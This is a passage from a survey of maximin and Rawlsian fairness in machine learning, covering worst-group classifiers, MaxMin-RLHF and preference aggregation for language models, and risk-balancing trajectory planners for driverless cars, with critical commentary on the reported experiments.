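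Protecting the worst group can greatly reduce overall accuracy. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The ordinary model predicted correctly for 89.5% of all patients but only 19.0% of its worst group. The minimax model predicted correctly for 72.6% of its worst group but only 76.2% of all patients, which means 133 more mistakes per 1,000 patients. That may be a good trade if a false alarm takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and a missed decline leads to a death, but it could be a very bad one with other stakes. A cruder method, which samples all eight groups equally often, achieved most of the gain, with 66.8% for the worst group and 79.4% overall. When the researchers adjusted the minimax model to equalise accuracy across groups, accuracy fell to 72.4% overall and 72.0% for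 the worst group.

### When predicting "no" for everyone wins

Some mistakes matter more than others. A false positive on COMPAS is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they won't, and it can help keep that person in jail. But a designer who applies minimax strictly to false positives gets a useless model that avoids them in every group by predicting that nobody will reoffend. The relaxed algorithm avoids this by minimising overall error while keeping the worst group's false-positive rate under a ceiling. In the COMPAS experiment, the model with the lowest overall error had a false-positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. A ceiling of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and a ceiling of zero gave 0.44.

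*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) splits each group by actual outcome, so a model can't do well by predicting the same thing for everyone. It treats women who reoffend and women who don't as separate groups, and a model that always predicts "no" is wrong about everyone in the first. Unless the resulting minimax model gives everyone the same answer, at least one group of real positives and one group of real negatives share its highest error rate. The split also exposes a lending model that is accurate about a minority overall but wrong about most of the minority applicants who would repay. However, the method treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which few doctors would accept when comparing false alarms with missed deaths.

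### Leximin and small errors of measurement

With three or more groups, many models can tie for the smallest worst-group error. MinimaxFairRelaxed chooses among them by average error. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) ask why a designer who cares about the worst-off should stop caring once the worst group's error has been minimised. They propose leximin instead, which they call lexicographic fairness.

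Leximin is fragile when the errors are estimates. Suppose one model has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and another has 0.502, 0 and 0.5. Leximin selects the first because its largest error is smaller. But if the designer overestimates the best achievable largest error by 0.001, an even mixture of the two models, with errors of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25, also qualifies. Leximin then selects the mixture because its second-highest error is far lower, and the third group's error rises from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues define a version of approximate leximin that remains stable under such small errors. They also replace limits on the second-highest or third-highest error with limits on sums of group errors, which keeps the problem convex and makes efficient algorithms possible.

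### Unknown groups and large networks

MinimaxFair requires a group label for each training example, which privacy law often stops developers from collecting. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 that works without these labels. The designer guesses the size of the smallest group worth protecting, and training minimises error under the worst shift in the data that a group of that size could represent. In effect, training ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. The researchers tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African American English and Standard American English, using ratings from 1,000 online tests to simulate how users would come and go. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of people willing to keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction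 with the majority dialect fell slightly. The testers were copying tweets assigned to them, so their ratings are weak evidence of how speakers of each dialect would react.

A model may make a large error on an example only because somebody mislabelled it. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a second model to find regions of the data where errors cluster. They reasoned that group membership correlates with other information, as race does with postcode, whereas random labelling mistakes are scattered. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The worst group's AUC rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school admissions, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. Race was also hardest to predict from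 the COMPAS data, where a simple model could guess it correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 90% for the income data and 94% for the admissions data.

The same experiments tested for levelling down. Lahoti and colleagues also tried a method that narrows the gap in false-positive rates between groups. With this method, the worst group's AUC was 0.835 on the income dataset and 0.645 on COMPAS, both lower than with ordinary training. On law school admissions it was 0.805, higher than with either ordinary training or their own method. Narrowing a gap can evidently help the worst-off group, but it does not always do so.

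Large neural networks create a different obstacle because they can fit every training example perfectly. This brings every group's training error to about zero and leaves a regulator with nothing to correct, even if the groups' errors on new cases differ widely. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) showed this on three tasks. In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird against a land background. Training to minimise the worst group's error raised that group's accuracy on new pictures from 60.0% to 76.9%. It made almost no difference on the other two tasks, which were recognising hair colour in photographs and judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

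The method worked on all three once the researchers stopped training before the network had fitted every example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new cases.

| Task | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Worst-group training stopped early, average | Worst-group training stopped early, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
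| Hair colour | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Early stopping alone does not explain the gains. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early on the bird task, accuracy for the worst group dropped to 6.7%. Protecting the worst group lowered average accuracy by one to four percentage points, far less than in the intensive care experiment, so the loss varies greatly from task to task.

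### A Rawlsian defence from a bank

Engineers have mostly borrowed Rawls's rule without arguing for it, and Hashimoto and colleagues expressly set aside the debate over his theory. In *MinMax fairness*, Barsotti and Koçer (2022), both of ING Analytics, part of the Dutch bank ING, try to argue for the rule. They compare their field to political philosophy before Rawls, with many definitions of fairness and no compelling reason to choose any of them. They adopt Rawls's argument from the veil of ignorance and read it as a reason to favour people with arbitrary disadvantages. They argue that these disadvantages appear in a predictive model as large systematic errors, so the fair model is the one that minimises the largest of these errors. They say a designer who follows this rule does not need to know anyone's race or disability, or to make predictions worse for one group to match another's.

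One example has ten past borrowers. The sixth repaid but, like four who defaulted, lives in a suburb, has no permanent job and has never travelled abroad. The model's error for this person is 0.475, above the 0.4 cut-off, so it predicts a default. Doubling the person's weight in training cuts the error to 0.311 and corrects the prediction without causing a new mistake. Requiring similar approval rates for the two ethnic groups in the data would have meant approving three people who defaulted.

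The veil of ignorance suits this setting because people seldom know in advance which models will misjudge them. But Barsotti and Koçer promise too much. They define a fair model as one that makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. This definition requires equal errors, so it would reject the model with errors of 0.30 and 0.10. They also suggest that helping the worst-off does not harm other groups, but the intensive care results show that it can harm them a lot. In the example, they choose whom to reweight after seeing who repaid, and then check the result on the same ten people.

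The riskiest claim that supporters of minimising the worst group's error make is that a designer can do without group labels. This assumes that the largest errors fall on disadvantaged people. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose own method uses no group labels, warned that the high-error groups it protects may not be those with a history of discrimination. They therefore called the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions.

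### Errors that nobody could avoid

Minimax counts a group's whole error, including the part that no model could remove. Suppose the lowest error that any model can achieve is 0.30 for group A and 0.05 for group B. Model P has errors of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, and model Q has errors of 0.32 and 0.08. Minimax selects P, even though P's error is only 0.02 lower than Q's for A and is 0.12 higher for B.

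*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares minimax with two rules that would choose Q. Minimax regret measures how far each group's error is above the lowest that group could have had. The largest regret is 0.15 under P and 0.03 under Q. The paper's own rule treats the groups as bargainers with a fallback, and maximises the smallest share of the possible improvement over that fallback that any group receives. If the fallback is an error of 0.50 for both groups, P gives A 100% of its possible improvement and B about 67%, while Q gives A 90% and B about 93%.

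All three rules protect whoever is doing worst, but they measure how badly a group is doing in different ways. Medicine favours plain minimax, because a patient whose illness the model misses is no better off if the mistake was hard to avoid. But a group that could easily have had accurate predictions and didn't get them has a complaint that only the other two rules take into account.

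## The case for training language models for the least satisfied group

A borrower either repays or doesn't, so everyone can agree when a lending model has made a mistake. Language models often lack such a shared standard, because one person wants a brief answer and another wants a thorough one. Developers instead use RLHF to train them on people's choices between answers, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this the foundational technique of current alignment work. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual version of RLHF follows the majority's preferences, and they propose training the model for whichever group it satisfies least.

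### How one reward model averages over people

RLHF has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, which gives them a starting model.
2. The starting model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and developers train the reward model on people's choices between them.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the size of the penalty.

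Developers usually train the reward model on the assumption that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person picks the first with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when r₁ is higher by 1.

The formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose group A is 80% of the people and picks a detailed answer over a brief one 90% of the time, while group B is the other 20% and picks the detailed answer 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.15 higher than the brief one. This difference would be 2.20 if the model learned from group A alone and −1.39 if it learned from group B alone. The pooled model therefore ranks the two answers in the wrong order for group B,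 and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

Reinforcement learning can then increase the majority's advantage. Training penalizes the language model for departing from the starting model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best model under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by exp(lead/β), where the lead is the difference between their rewards. If the starting model writes both kinds of answer equally often, the trained model writes the detailed kind 76% of the time when β is 1, 91% when β is 0.5 and 99% when β is 0.25. When β is low, the fifth of users who prefer the other kind can end up with almost none of the answers they prefer.

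Chakraborty and colleagues prove that pooling always averages this way. The fitted probability of each choice is η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …, where pₖ is group k's probability and ηₖ is its share of the data. That share depends on whom the developer hired to compare answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative pool of contractors combines their preferences by an implicit rule, rather than reflecting society's preferences.

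### A lower bound on the loss

To measure what a group loses, Chakraborty and colleagues compare the pooled model with one trained for that group alone, scoring both by the group's own reward. They call the difference the alignment gap. For group u, their theorem states that

gapᵤ ≥ C × ε × (1 − ηᵤ)

where ηᵤ is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its tastes stand apart, and C is a positive number that depends on β and on the features of an answer that the reward model uses. The guaranteed gap grows as the group's tastes become more unusual and as its share shrinks.

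With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. For a choice between two answers, that is the difference between the groups' probabilities of picking the first one. In the example, ε is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so ε × (1 − η) is 0.56 for group B and 0.14 for group A. If group B's share fell from 20% to 5%, its figure would rise to about 0.67. If its members picked the detailed answer 60% of the time instead of 20%, it would fall to 0.24. (The sketch of the proof squares the distance between the two reward models, which suggests that ε(1 − η) belongs in the bound as a square too. Both effects would still run in the same direction.)

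When there are more than two groups, the theorem covers only the group whose tastes differ most from the others'. Chakraborty and colleagues call this group the minority, although it need not be the smallest.

Chakraborty and colleagues also describe the theorem as an impossibility result, which is a little misleading as an argument for maximin, because when people disagree, any single model, including one trained by maximin, serves somebody worse than a model tailored to them would. The theorem explains why pooling puts most of the loss on small and unusual groups. The claim that a developer should protect whichever group does worst needs a further premise, which they take from the economist Amartya Sen's account of maximin, a rule they call egalitarian.

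### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method first sorts people into groups by their choices, then trains one language model for all of them:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with a separate reward model for each.
2. For each person, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that person's choices together, and assign the person to the group whose model fits best.
3. Refit each reward model on the choices of the people now in its group, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
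4. Estimate the average reward that each group would get from the current language model, and find the group with the lowest.
5. Update the language model slightly in favour of that group, keeping the usual penalty, and return to step 4.

The sorting in steps 2 and 3 is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way of fitting models to data from unknown groups. Suppose someone has made three choices. If one reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the product is 0.224. If another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the product is 0.162, so the person joins the first model's group. Developers need several choices from each person and a record of who made them, but they don't need anyone's race, age or religion.

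Steps 4 and 5 do the same job as the regulator in MinimaxFair, except that they give all the weight to one group at a time. Once the updates have raised group B's reward above group A's, group A receives the next update. The comparison in step 4 assumes that a reward of 2 means the same in both groups, which people's choices alone cannot establish.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The smaller experiment trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. The feedback came from a sentiment classifier and a measure of length rather than from people, with 80% favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, whereas MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about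 sentiment, so the same reviews could satisfy both groups. The experiment doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group means disappointing the other.

For the larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In place of human annotators, they used GPT-4 with written descriptions of different tastes. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The table gives the share of choices that a single pooled reward model predicted correctly as one group came to outnumber the other.

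| Ratio of groups | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 |

At 2:1, the reward model already got fewer than half of the minority's choices right, which is worse than guessing. The overall figure weights the two groups equally. Weighting them by the 10:1 ratio instead gives about 0.69, almost the same as when the groups are equal in size, so a developer who checked only the average across users would not notice the problem.

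The clustering put every simulated user in the right group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then tested the finished language models on 50 prompts. For each taste, GPT-4 judged how often a trained model's answer beat the original Tulu2-7B's. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 column.

| Data set and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.50% | 56.00% | 55.11% |
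| P1, group B | 60.00% | 51.97% | 45.08% |
| P2, group A | 54.50% | 53.73% | 53.96% |
| P2, group B | 56.00% | 54.00% | 45.98% |
| P3, group A | 57.78% | 55.85% | 56.00% |
| P3, group B | 55.56% | 52.62% | 45.00% |

With pooled training at 10:1, the minority's win rate was below 50% in all three data sets, so on this measure training had made the model worse for them. MaxMin-RLHF raised their win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with no visible harm to the majority.

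Much of that gain may come from more balanced data. The clustering experiment used an even mix of users, so pooled training at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, MaxMin-RLHF's lead for group B is 8.0 points on P1, 2.0 on P2 and 2.9 on P3. Balancing the groups alone closed 46% to 80% of the gap between the 10:1 baseline and MaxMin-RLHF. A similar shortcut achieved most of the gain in the intensive care experiment. But developers can only balance groups they have already identified, while MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups automatically.

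With 50 prompts, chance could move a single win rate by about 14 points in either direction, so leads of 2 or 3 points mean little. The larger gaps are more believable because they appear in all three data sets. But GPT-4 acted as both annotator and judge, and all the simulated users in a group followed the same description. The experiment shows that the method can find and serve groups when a researcher has built them into the data, but real people's tastes may overlap too much to form such groups.

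Later work on reward models has much the same limits. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also concludes that averaging systematically underserves minority preferences, but it too used controlled preference data and changed only the reward-learning stage. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead applies the equal-error requirement to the reward model, which must perform about equally well for every group, so it carries the same risk of levelling down.

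### Minimum, average and adaptive rules

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) ran a harder test with real survey data in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes and treated each country as a group. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had to rank the answers to each question from most to least popular. In this federated set-up, a central server sends out the model's rankings, each country keeps its data and sends back a score, and the server combines the scores into one reward.

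The score gives credit for each option ranked in exactly the right place, with more credit for places near the top. With four options, the places are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points out of 10, so a ranking with only the first and last options right scores 0.5. The researchers compared four ways of combining the countries' scores.

| Rule | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
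| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Training on the minimum gave the lowest result in both columns, and training on the average gave the worst-off country its best result. The differences in the last column are small, but they don't support maximin.

Part of the explanation may be that the minimum rule took the lowest score on each question separately. Suppose a model scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two questions for one country, and 0.3 and 0.9 for another. Each country averages 0.6, but the lowest score on each question is 0.3. A second model that scores 0.5 on both questions for both countries ranks higher under this rule, although both countries have a lower average. MaxMin-RLHF avoids the problem because it averages over prompts before it identifies the lowest-scoring group.

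The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, but still counts the others. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) develops this rule further. The server keeps a running score h for each group, equal to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the newest result, and sets the group's weight in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1). Groups with running scores of 0.5 and 0.4 get weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. If their current scores are also 0.5 and 0.4, a small gain for the second group raises the combined reward about three times as much as the same gain for the first. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server returns to a plain average.

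The 2026 study repeated the ranking task on three small models. Each cell gives the average score, then the score for the worst-served country.

| Model | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

This time the minimum rule served the worst-off country better than the average rule did on every model, though on Llama the average score fell from 0.526 to 0.451. APPA did better than either rule on both the worst-off country's score and the average score. Its largest advantage for the worst-off country was on Gemma, where it scored 28% higher than the average rule. That figure somewhat overstates APPA's benefit, because Gemma had scored 0.434 for its worst-off country before any of this training. APPA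 raised that score by 6%, while the minimum and average rules both lowered it.

APPA does not always do best for the worst-served group. When the groups were American demographic groups instead of countries, the worst-served group scored 0.294 under the minimum rule and 0.285 under APPA on Llama, and 0.237 and 0.230 on Qwen. The choice between the minimum and average rules mattered less on another task, predicting what share of people in each country picks each answer. On Gemma, the worst-served country scored 0.808 under the minimum rule and 0.812 under the average rule, though on Qwen it scored 0.786 and 0.706.

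The two studies got opposite results for Gemma on the same kind of ranking task. Averaging was better for the worst-served country in the 2025 study, while the minimum was better in the 2026 one. Neither study reports error ranges, so details of the training may matter as much as the rule. Both also scored the models against another model's predictions of each group's answers, which fill gaps in the surveys. The results favour giving badly served groups extra weight, but they are weak evidence for training on the minimum alone.

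### The utilitarian case for averaging true utilities

A utilitarian can accept nearly everything that Chakraborty and colleagues say against pooled RLHF, because pooled RLHF averages people's choices rather than how much they benefit. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) want a reward model that recovers average utility, and they justify this aim with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which does not use the veil of ignorance. The theorem assumes that both individual and social preferences between risky options follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be measured by the sum of individual utilities, up to a choice of scale.

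Someone who prefers maximin has to reject one of these conditions, most plausibly the one that requires society's preferences to follow the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to group A and 0 to group B, and another is worth 0 to A and 1 to B. Under maximin each answer is worth 0, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, because that is what each group can expect from it. The axioms don't allow a gamble between two equally good options to be better than both. A defender of maximin can reply that the coin toss is better because it gives each group a fair chance.

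Pooled RLHF can rank options very differently from average utility. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer a new option, by 1 unit, and the other 30% strongly dislike it. If they dislike it by 10 units, its average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority pick the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never do. It therefore wins about 51% of all comparisons, and the reward model ranks it first. If the minority disliked it by 100 units, the choices would hardly change, because the minority already reject it almost every time.

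Aouad and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions about the data, pooled RLHF weights each person by how uncertain their choices are. The weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person makes a given choice. This is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time. Pooled RLHF therefore gives the least weight to the people who care most, which is as objectionable to a utilitarian as to a follower of Rawls.

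The sign estimator trains the reward model to rank as many pairs of responses as possible the way people did, rather than to fit the probability of each choice. This recovers the ranking by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every unusual taste, an equal and opposite one is just as common.

That assumption excludes the case that matters most to supporters of maximin. In the 70/30 example, the new option wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also ranks it first, even though its average utility is negative. For a single pair of answers, the method amounts to a majority vote. The method is utilitarian only when no small group has much more at stake than everyone else.

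The assumption did little harm in the experiment. Aouad and colleagues used 43,834 pairs of answers and 200 simulated personas, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer each answer. Compared with pooled RLHF, the sign estimator cut the angle between the estimated and true average tastes from about 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs it ranked differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%. It also did better than the clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF, which improved on pooled RLHF with two clusters but did worse with three or five. However, the target was average utility, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better for the least satisfied group.

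Researchers also disagree about how badly ordinary RLHF does by the utilitarian standard. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call satisfying users on average a minimal requirement for serving people who disagree. They measure failure by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method delivers, and find that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their utilities more reliably. But Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse a version of RLHF that caps rewards and conclude that it is a decent utilitarian method. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a remaining shortfall. After training, the welfare effects of giving each data source slightly more weight average to zero, but an efficient result would require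 each effect to be zero.

### Different answers for different groups

Maximin and averaging both produce one compromise for everyone, but a language model with user accounts can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two answers, each worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. Any fixed mixture of the answers gives an average utility of 0.5. A model that has access to each user's type can raise the average to 1 by giving each user the answer they value.

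Their algorithm learns from one comparison per user and handles overlapping groups, so a user can count as both a doctor and a teenager. It compares each group's result with the best that any fixed mixture of answers could do for that group, and guarantees a limit on distortion for all groups at once. This guarantee is stronger than a minimax one, which only minimizes the worst-served group's loss. It prevents a group that is easy to please from getting poor answers merely because another group is harder to please.

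The guarantee still depends on how much people's choices reveal about the strength of their preferences. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose the better of two answers 88% of the time when the answers differ as much as possible in utility, the limit on distortion is about 1.3. If they choose it almost every time, the limit can be 5 or more, because near-certain choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for an established method that gives everyone the same mixture. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which one each user belongs to. Separate answers also don't help when many people must read the same text, such as a public notice.

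## The case for extra weight without absolute priority

Under strict maximin, no gain to other people can justify even a tiny loss to whoever is worst off. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off but thinks this goes too far can instead give a harm more weight when it falls on somebody who is already doing badly, while still letting large enough benefits to others outweigh it. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, places it between the utilitarian rule, whose critics say it does too little to even out benefits, and maximin, whose critics say it ignores everyone except the worst-off. Unlike maximin, prioritarianism requires the designer to choose a number for how much more the worst-off count.

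### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Leben's car applies one rule to every choice. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner from the Technical University of Munich that combines several. It works in four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible paths from the car's current position and estimates every road user's risk on each one.
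2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A fully valid path has to keep risk below a maximum acceptable level.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any.
4. The car follows the cheapest path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated with formulas fitted to American crash records, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. It depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. That change is the impact speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the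 bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. Unlike Leben's car, the planner does not consider anyone's age.

The limit on acceptable risk can rule out a manoeuvre before the planner compares costs. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, the car stays behind them, however much time overtaking would save. When no valid path exists, the planner chooses among the invalid ones by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort.

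### Four principles in one sum

For valid paths, the total cost adds risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁R

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each principle counts.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| B, total risk | The average risk across all road users |
| E, equality | The average difference in risk between two road users |
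| M, maximin | The greatest possible harm to anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| R, responsibility | Each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility for it, then added up |

The last term of Equation 7 in the preprint repeats the symbol for total risk where, according to the explanation, the symbol for responsibility should be. As printed, the first and last terms would cancel, and total risk would not count.

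The responsibility term lowers the weight of risks that people bring on themselves, for example by running in front of a driverless car because they know it will stop. Drivers of heavy vehicles also carry a small share of responsibility however they behave. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the discount should never give the car a reason to endanger someone who bears responsibility, but the printed formula does not guarantee this. It divides total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. With five road users, someone who is 50% responsible for their risk adds a fifth of that risk to the first term and subtracts half of it in the last, so the sum the car minimises falls as their risk rises. Dividing both terms by the number of road users solves the problem.

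The equality term can cause levelling down, as equal-error requirements do in predictive models. Suppose two people each face a risk of 0.05 on the first path, while on the second one faces 0.05 and the other 0.01. The average risks are 0.05 and 0.03, and the differences are 0 and 0.04. If the weights are equal and the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, the terms for total risk and equality add up to 0.05 on the first path and 0.07 on the second. The planner therefore takes the first path, even though the second is safer for one person and no riskier for the other.

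### The worst harm, however unlikely

Unlike Leben's rule, the planner's maximin term ignores probability. Suppose only one person is in danger. On one path they face a harm of 0.9 with probability 0.001, and on another a harm of 0.5 with probability 0.3. The maximin term favours the second path because 0.5 is less than 0.9, even though a crash is 300 times as likely there. Leben's algorithm compares chances of survival. If the harm score is treated as the chance of dying in the crash, the person's chance of survival is 0.9991 on the first path and 0.85 on the second, so the algorithm chooses the first.

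Geisslinger and colleagues separate harm from probability because a high chance of a minor injury and a low chance of death can have the same risk score. The worry is reasonable, but ignoring probability altogether is drastic. Rawls's first condition for using maximin was a lack of reliable probabilities, but their planner has just estimated them.

The other terms are meant to limit the influence of the maximin term, but equal weights do not give the terms equal influence. In the example, the risks are 0.0009 and 0.15, and equality plays no part because only one person is in danger. With equal weights and γ set to 1, the terms add up to 0.9009 for the first path and 0.65 for the second, so the planner still chooses the second path, which has the lower total but the likelier crash. Raising γ shrinks the harm term, but γ has to exceed 18 before the choice changes. γ and the weights determine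 what kind of priority the planner gives the worst-off and how much, and a designer cannot judge the amount from the weights alone.

### What the simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection that includes recorded traffic and hand-made dangerous situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They gave the principles equal weight, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

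Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each type of road user. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner, and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in cars, because a collision does them more harm. The accidents in the simulation gave weaker support, because the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, though there were few accidents to compare.

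These results support counting other people's risks, but they provide little evidence about maximin. The planner combined total risk, equality and maximin, and the researchers did not test the maximin term alone. A utilitarian planner also counts pedestrians, so it too might have beaten a planner that ignores them.

### German and European guidance

Official guidance on driverless cars favours combining principles. As Geisslinger and colleagues report, Germany's ethics code supports "balancing risks", and an expert group advising the European Commission treats unavoidable crashes as extreme cases of ordinary risk management. The European group calls for "shared ethical principles in risk management" and holds that no single principle is enough, which counts against both purely maximin and purely utilitarian cars. It also wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected to a similar level as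 other road users. In the simulations, the Munich planner came closer to that standard but did not meet it. Its designers leave the final weights, and who should set them, to public debate.

Public opinion in Germany also seems to conflict with strict maximin. For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked 1,807 people to position a driverless car between two other vehicles. The chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Under maximin, the car stays in the middle however many people each vehicle carries, because moving towards either one raises the highest individual risk. On average, respondents moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer passengers, even when they imagined riding in the driverless car themselves.

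The respondents also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference was only marginally significant. It is hard to interpret this as extra protection for the vulnerable, since every crash in the survey was equally deadly. The respondents considered how many people were at risk, as both utilitarians and prioritarians would, and the survey does not show which view they were closer to.

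### Later planners

Wei and Wang (2023) clarified the balance between total harm and the protection of vulnerable people in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*. They modified the Munich planner by adding a penalty for paths with high total risk and improving the network that predicts other road users' movements, then ran the original and modified planners in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. The table gives the total harm from collisions. The harm in the last column is included in the column before it.

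| Planner | Scenarios completed | Total harm | Own car | Everyone else | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 70.70% | 22.35 | 11.50 | 10.84 | 3.11 |
| Wei and Wang | 77.95% | 18.16 | 9.86 | 8.30 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, while harm to pedestrians and cyclists rose by 11%. Wei and Wang suggest that they may have given total risk too much weight. They also changed the prediction network, so their experiment cannot show which change caused the increase. The result still illustrates Hölzer's (2025) warning in *Enter Technico* that a system with fewer crashes overall may shift danger onto vulnerable road users.

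Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same total-risk, equality and maximin terms differently. Their car learns by trial and error to make progress while keeping its accumulated risk score under a limit. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by the driverless car company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The average risk to other people was 0.071 under the strictest limit, compared with 0.099 when the score counted only the car's own risk and 0.398 for a car trained without a risk score.

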